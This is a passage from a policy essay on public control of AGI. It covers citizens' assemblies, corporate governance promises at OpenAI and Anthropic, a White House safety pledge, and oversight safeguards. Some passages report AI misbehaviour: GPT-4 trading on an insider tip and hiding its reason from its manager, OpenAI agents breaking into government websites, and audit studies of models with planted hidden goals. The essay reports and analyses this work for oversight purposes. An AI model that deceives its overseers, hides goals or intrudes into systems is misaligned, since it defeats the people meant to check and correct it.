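This prevents some abuses but can also deny a minority protection. If 95 per cent of the small group and 30 per cent of the large one want a new right, the proposal scores only 0.29. A minority's basic rights therefore shouldn't depend on winning these votes. Constitutions and courts can stop an ordinary majority from authorising some uses of AGI, such as torture or spying on opponents.

Courts can fail too, and a determined majority may change the constitution. But rule by a few is worse on this point, because everyone else depends on the restraint of a small minority. In the survey about punishing evil people in hell, supporters of eternal suffering were a minority in all six countries. They would probably lose an open vote, but one of them could still become a dictator.

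### Keeping organisers from steering the result

Organisers can influence an assembly by choosing its questions, experts and participants. One of the Swiss assembly's proposals asks for lasting public funding of AI research and names EPFL, the university that organised the assembly, as its first example. A professor from EPFL's AI centre gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. Members viewed AI more favourably at the end of the assembly than before it.

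This doesn't prove that anyone steered the members. People may become less afraid of something as they learn about it, and the members also proposed taxes and audits that AI companies might well dislike. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people who have been skilfully steered may not notice, so the ratings can't show whether it happened.

Using one AI model to translate and guide discussions in 70 countries adds a further risk, because a bias in that model can affect every discussion. OpenAI also relied on one of its own models to judge where people in its consultation disagreed with its rules.

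The best remedy is to divide the organisers' power. The body that pays for an assembly shouldn't pick the experts, and supporters and opponents of AGI could each nominate some. Members should be able to call other witnesses and change the question they are asked. For a decision as important as whether to build AGI, a government could also run two assemblies with different organisers. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be less likely that the organisers had steered them there. If they disagreed, the legislature would know not to rely on either.

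### People outside the leading countries

Even a perfect American referendum would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. If Ohio's voters force a data centre abroad, people who had no part in the vote will live with its noise and its demand for water. An AGI built by an American company could change the work and security of people everywhere.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares essays from 2024 in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei described the future they hoped AI would bring. In these essays, people suffering from disease and poverty in developing countries feature prominently as beneficiaries but have no part in deciding what that future should be. Barkett points out that the two men's companies, unlike governments, have no formal democratic accountability for the visions they promote.

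The United Nations has begun to hear from other governments. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 attendees from over 100 countries. The meeting ended with a summary in which its chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it. A second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027.

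However, governments and organisations took part, and a delegation from a dictatorship doesn't necessarily speak for its people. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a campaign to add a citizens' track to the UN process, through which ordinary people would contribute. If organisers drew 1,000 people by lot from around the world, only about 40 would be American. Such an assembly could claim to represent humanity better than any company or government, but the United States would almost certainly refuse to be bound by its decisions.

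The most practical answer for now is to combine a global assembly's advice with the power that individual countries already have. A government can decide which AI services may operate in its market and whether companies may build data centres on its land. Countries that supply chips or the machines to make them can demand more. If several countries made an assembly's recommendation a condition of trade, companies would have a commercial reason to follow it. The poorest countries have little to bargain with, so they would still depend on the others to include them.

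## Checking whether promises to share power are binding

A company can consult the public, or promise it a share of the profits, and later change its mind. Four questions help to judge whether a commitment would hold:

- Who can see whether the company or government keeps it?
- Who can enforce it?
- Who can change it?
- What does a breach cost?

The penalty for breaking a promise has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. Suppose breaking a promise would earn a company $10 billion, and it has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. Only a penalty above $20 billion would deter a purely selfish company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows at most $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for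 a company that takes in $50 billion. Bad publicity, lawsuits and resignations add to the deterrent, and some directors will keep a promise because they believe in it.

Another weakness of promises about AGI is that the company may be too powerful to punish by the time it has to keep them. A commitment is more reliable if the company hands over something, such as voting shares or a set of model weights, before it has AGI.

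### OpenAI's promises since 2015

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and encouraged their researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. By 2018 OpenAI also expected to publish less, for safety and security reasons.

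In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, set up a company under its control that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above investors' limits would go to the non-profit.

The board of OpenAI's non-profit had the legal power to enforce the mission, and it dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board. The board may have been wrong to dismiss him, but it couldn't use its main power against the wishes of the staff and the investors.

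OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

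The restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns. Suppose those limits had added up to $1 trillion and AGI produced $20 trillion for the owners. The Foundation would have received $19 trillion under the old terms, but a 26 per cent stake would bring it $5.2 trillion. It can get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold, but its stake would shrink if OpenAI sold new shares to other investors. If OpenAI earns only modest profits, the new terms are better for the Foundation, since the old ones gave it little until investors had reached their limits. But the promise to share the wealth mattered most if OpenAI built AGI, and in that case the Foundation would probably receive much less than under the old terms.

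In the April 2026 principles, Altman promised that OpenAI would "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" among a small number of people. He wrote that democratic processes, and not only AI companies, should settle key decisions about AI. In June, OpenAI added the aim of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the principles with the 2018 charter, which was mainly about safety and long-term risks, and suggests that the change could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. The principles don't repeat the charter's promise to stop competing and help another project. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with other AGI efforts.

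Customers can see what OpenAI sells and at what price, but not how much better its internal models are. Nobody outside the company has a clear right to enforce its principles, though the attorneys general can enforce the conditions of its restructuring, so breaking the principles would mostly damage OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI can also change them whenever it likes. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why it does so, and can already imagine giving up some of users' freedom for resilience.

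There is a good reason for this flexibility. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now considers that worry misplaced. A company permanently bound to its 2019 beliefs would have made some bad decisions. But a legislator can't treat a principle as a protection if the company may revise it when keeping it becomes expensive. Altman could make the promise firmer by naming a decision that OpenAI will leave to an outside body and giving that body the legal power to make it.

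### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic has written its commitment into its ownership structure. The plan it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, has five classes of shares, one of which the public could buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each of those shares carries one vote, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything except the choice of most directors.

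According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra voting power. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but doing so wouldn't reduce their votes. If they owned 10 per cent of the company between them, they would keep 2 per cent of its value and 50.1 per cent of the votes. Their control would end only after the holding company had had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

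The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group meant to keep Anthropic to its mission of benefiting humanity, elects most of the company's board. Its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch reporting, names four of them, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees fill their own vacancies, so the company can't simply appoint allies to the trust.

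The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' special share is enough to elect the other three. But when the trust nominates someone for one particular seat of its four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote. So the trust and the founders can each count on three seats, and the seventh may depend on the employees.

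This matters because employees own a great deal of Anthropic stock. Rattner's comparison put the average holding of founders and employees at about $82 million. If the trust wanted a director who would slow the company down, it might have to persuade people who could lose a lot of money. It would also face large bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

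*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the main arguments for and against Anthropic's governance structure. The structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but it also leaves a small group to judge what is safe, who gets access and which uses are acceptable. It limits shareholders' power without giving any of that power to the public.

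Anthropic is now more visible to outsiders than OpenAI, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks, and shareholders can sue if it seriously misleads them. Görgen notes that risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Enforcement is limited to fewer people. The trustees can replace directors, and Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock between them sue a listed public benefit corporation that neglects its mission, but it doesn't let customers or other citizens do so.

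The trust's powers have no end date, but shareholders may be able to change them. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies, the founders hold a substantial share of the votes needed to change the trust. Anyone assessing the trust should find out who can amend it before looking at who the trustees are.

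On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

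The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development even if competitors did not. Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors carry on. That may be true, but competitors were also racing when Anthropic made the commitments. Anthropic dropped them even though the trust existed throughout. The trustees may well have agreed with the change, in which case the commitments held only as long as the people in charge supported them.

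Investors seemed unconcerned by the statement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7 per cent above the price at which Anthropic had sold them. Share prices reflect many things, but this is some evidence that a damaged reputation for safety does a leading AI company little financial harm.

### The "morally binding" commitment at the White House

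The commitment of 29 September 2026 is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The commitment is about safety and doesn't give anyone a share in AI's use, its profits or decisions about it. But auditors who can inspect frontier models for safety could also check whether someone is using the models to gain power.

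Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four steps. Each company will control and monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

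The commitment at first had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards in place and aim to have held the first meeting of the directors' committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

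Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the commitment also doesn't define the qualifications or independence an auditor needs, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the commitment does lack these definitions. The public also learns nothing from reports that go only to a company's own directors.

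Companies sometimes don't know what their own systems have done. Görgen reports that OpenAI failed to notice its agents' intrusions into American government websites, and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them. An auditor who relied on OpenAI's records would have missed these intrusions. When OpenAI did learn, in August, that another agent had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

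Nobody has a clear duty to enforce the commitment. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of "consequences" but didn't say what they would be.

The government has since created a task force that could put pressure on companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a case even though the pledge has no legal force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force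 warned companies against reporting incidents late and is building a system to receive the reports. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October.

A company that breaks the commitment may still be sued under other laws. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law in the Hugging Face incident. If the court agrees, OpenAI will face legal consequences under that law that the White House commitment doesn't impose.

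Supporters can reply that voluntary steps are better than none while Congress is deadlocked. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment in many ways as a route to self-regulation, and Zuckerberg called it a start. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

AI companies' earlier pledges give reason for caution. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would do some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the promises didn't settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping such promises. OpenAI came first with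 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero in that area. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to check.

Companies have kept making pledges. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in November, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge lacks effective enforcement. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that several companies agreed to ten further principles in December after a meeting with King Charles III. Legislators should ask what each new pledge lets outsiders check or enforce that the previous one did not.

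### Safeguards that would let outsiders check

Some companies already publish rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Under that constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anyone with access to Claude can test whether it refuses. But Anthropic said the constitution covered its general-access models and not some specialised ones. A law could require companies to publish rules for every powerful model, including those they use internally or supply to an army.

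In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers and officials should. This could restore part of the check on rulers that automation removes. It would work badly if the law was unclear or the ruler had rewritten it, so agents would also need to refuse to help suspend elections or ignore the courts.

There is some evidence that capable models don't obey the law by default. In 2023 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio, pressed it to make money and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip illegally and then hid the real reason from its manager. Developers have since improved how they train models, but a test like this can't recreate a constitutional crisis, in which even judges may disagree about who is lawfully in charge.

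Researchers have tested audits for hidden goals more directly. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only the access a customer has, failed. Anthropic then built AI agents to do the same work. In a realistic version of the test, a single agent found the planted problem in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent.

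These results suggest that a law on audits should guarantee access to weights and training data. They don't show that auditors could find a secret loyalty in a frontier model. The teams were looking for a goal that researchers had planted for the exercise, whereas skilled insiders would try to hide a loyalty they planted. When auditors find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no secret loyalty or they missed it. Ordinary safety training is no substitute for audits, because it failed to remove planted hidden behaviour in a 2024 experiment by Anthropic.

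Inspecting logs of internal use could reveal a plot even if the model was sound. If a plotter had to make 500 incriminating requests and an inspector read a random 1 per cent of all requests, the inspector would have a 99 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 500, but would still have to recognise it. Someone outside the plotter's control would need to store the logs. California already requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but continuous outside inspection of logs remains a proposal.

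Employees often know about problems first. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. But speaking publicly can be expensive. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting this to cost about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. California's act now protects employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report problems within the company. These protections would be better still if staff throughout a company could also warn a legislature about a suspected attempt to gain power, which may not look like a safety problem.

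Courts can already make AI companies hand over logs they would prefer to keep private. In the New York Times' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Such orders can endanger ordinary users' privacy, but logs of what a company's own staff do with its best model would expose far fewer people. Because lawsuits are slow, legislatures would also need their own technical staff, the power to summon executives and permission to test internal models. Giving legislatures all three is still mostly a proposal.

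### Signs that sharing is only apparent

Several warning signs are visible without any technical inspection:

- Many people use the AI, but the company can end or weaken their access. A personal AGI that runs only on OpenAI's computers would fit this description.
- The people under supervision can replace their supervisors or force them out, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.
- The public can buy shares but can't outvote the founders.
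- A company publishes older models while keeping much stronger ones for its own staff.
- The company pays the auditor, sets the scope of the audit and alone receives the report.
- The promise takes effect only after AGI, and the company decides when that is. OpenAI and Microsoft partly dealt with this in their October 2025 agreement, under which independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

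A single one of these signs doesn't prove bad faith. A company may have to cut off a customer who is planning an attack, and founders may want control so that investors can't force them to take risks. A useful test is to ask which parts of the arrangement would still bind the worst person who could plausibly take over the company tomorrow.

### Whether controlling companies strengthens governments

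Someone has to receive the reports, read the logs and punish breaches, usually a government. In August 2026 Altman said he worried that people frightened of AI would give up "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, takes this as a reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Altman's worry is reasonable, particularly as more than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. But leaving companies unregulated would keep the power with executives like Altman.

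A law that kept officials away from frontier models to prevent abuse would also cause problems, because fewer people would be watching the companies and the government would have to rely on those companies to understand the technology. Companies can also restrain governments, though one without other customers might give in to pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain.

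Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by separating the power to inspect or stop an AI from the power to use it. An inspector who can only examine a model or ask a court to halt it doesn't gain an AI workforce. Dividing these powers among several bodies also makes it harder for one person to abuse them.

| Safeguard | What a head of government could do with sole control | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|
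| Outside audits | Choose friendly auditors and hide bad results | The legislature sets the qualifications, and several bodies receive the reports |
| Logs of internal use | Read private conversations or take company secrets | Inspectors need a court's permission to see personal details |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Bury warnings about the government's own AI | Staff can go directly to legislators of any party |
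| Orders to stop a model | Threaten companies that support the opposition | Orders are public and lapse unless a court confirms them |
| AI that obeys the law | Change the law to permit abuses | Changing the most important limits takes the consent of several branches of government |

The same safeguards should apply to the AI that governments use. If a company must log its staff's requests but a ministry needn't, someone planning to abuse AI will prefer to work through the ministry. Military and intelligence secrets make public reporting difficult, but a legislative committee that includes the opposition could inspect the records in private. The current American task force lacks this balance because its leaders are all executive branch officials, including its chairman, the director of national intelligence, who answers to the president.

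Several bodies sharing oversight will react more slowly than one. If an AI agent is attacking hospitals, stopping it can't wait for a week of court hearings. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary emergency power that would deal with this, but officials should have no right to use a model themselves while it is halted.
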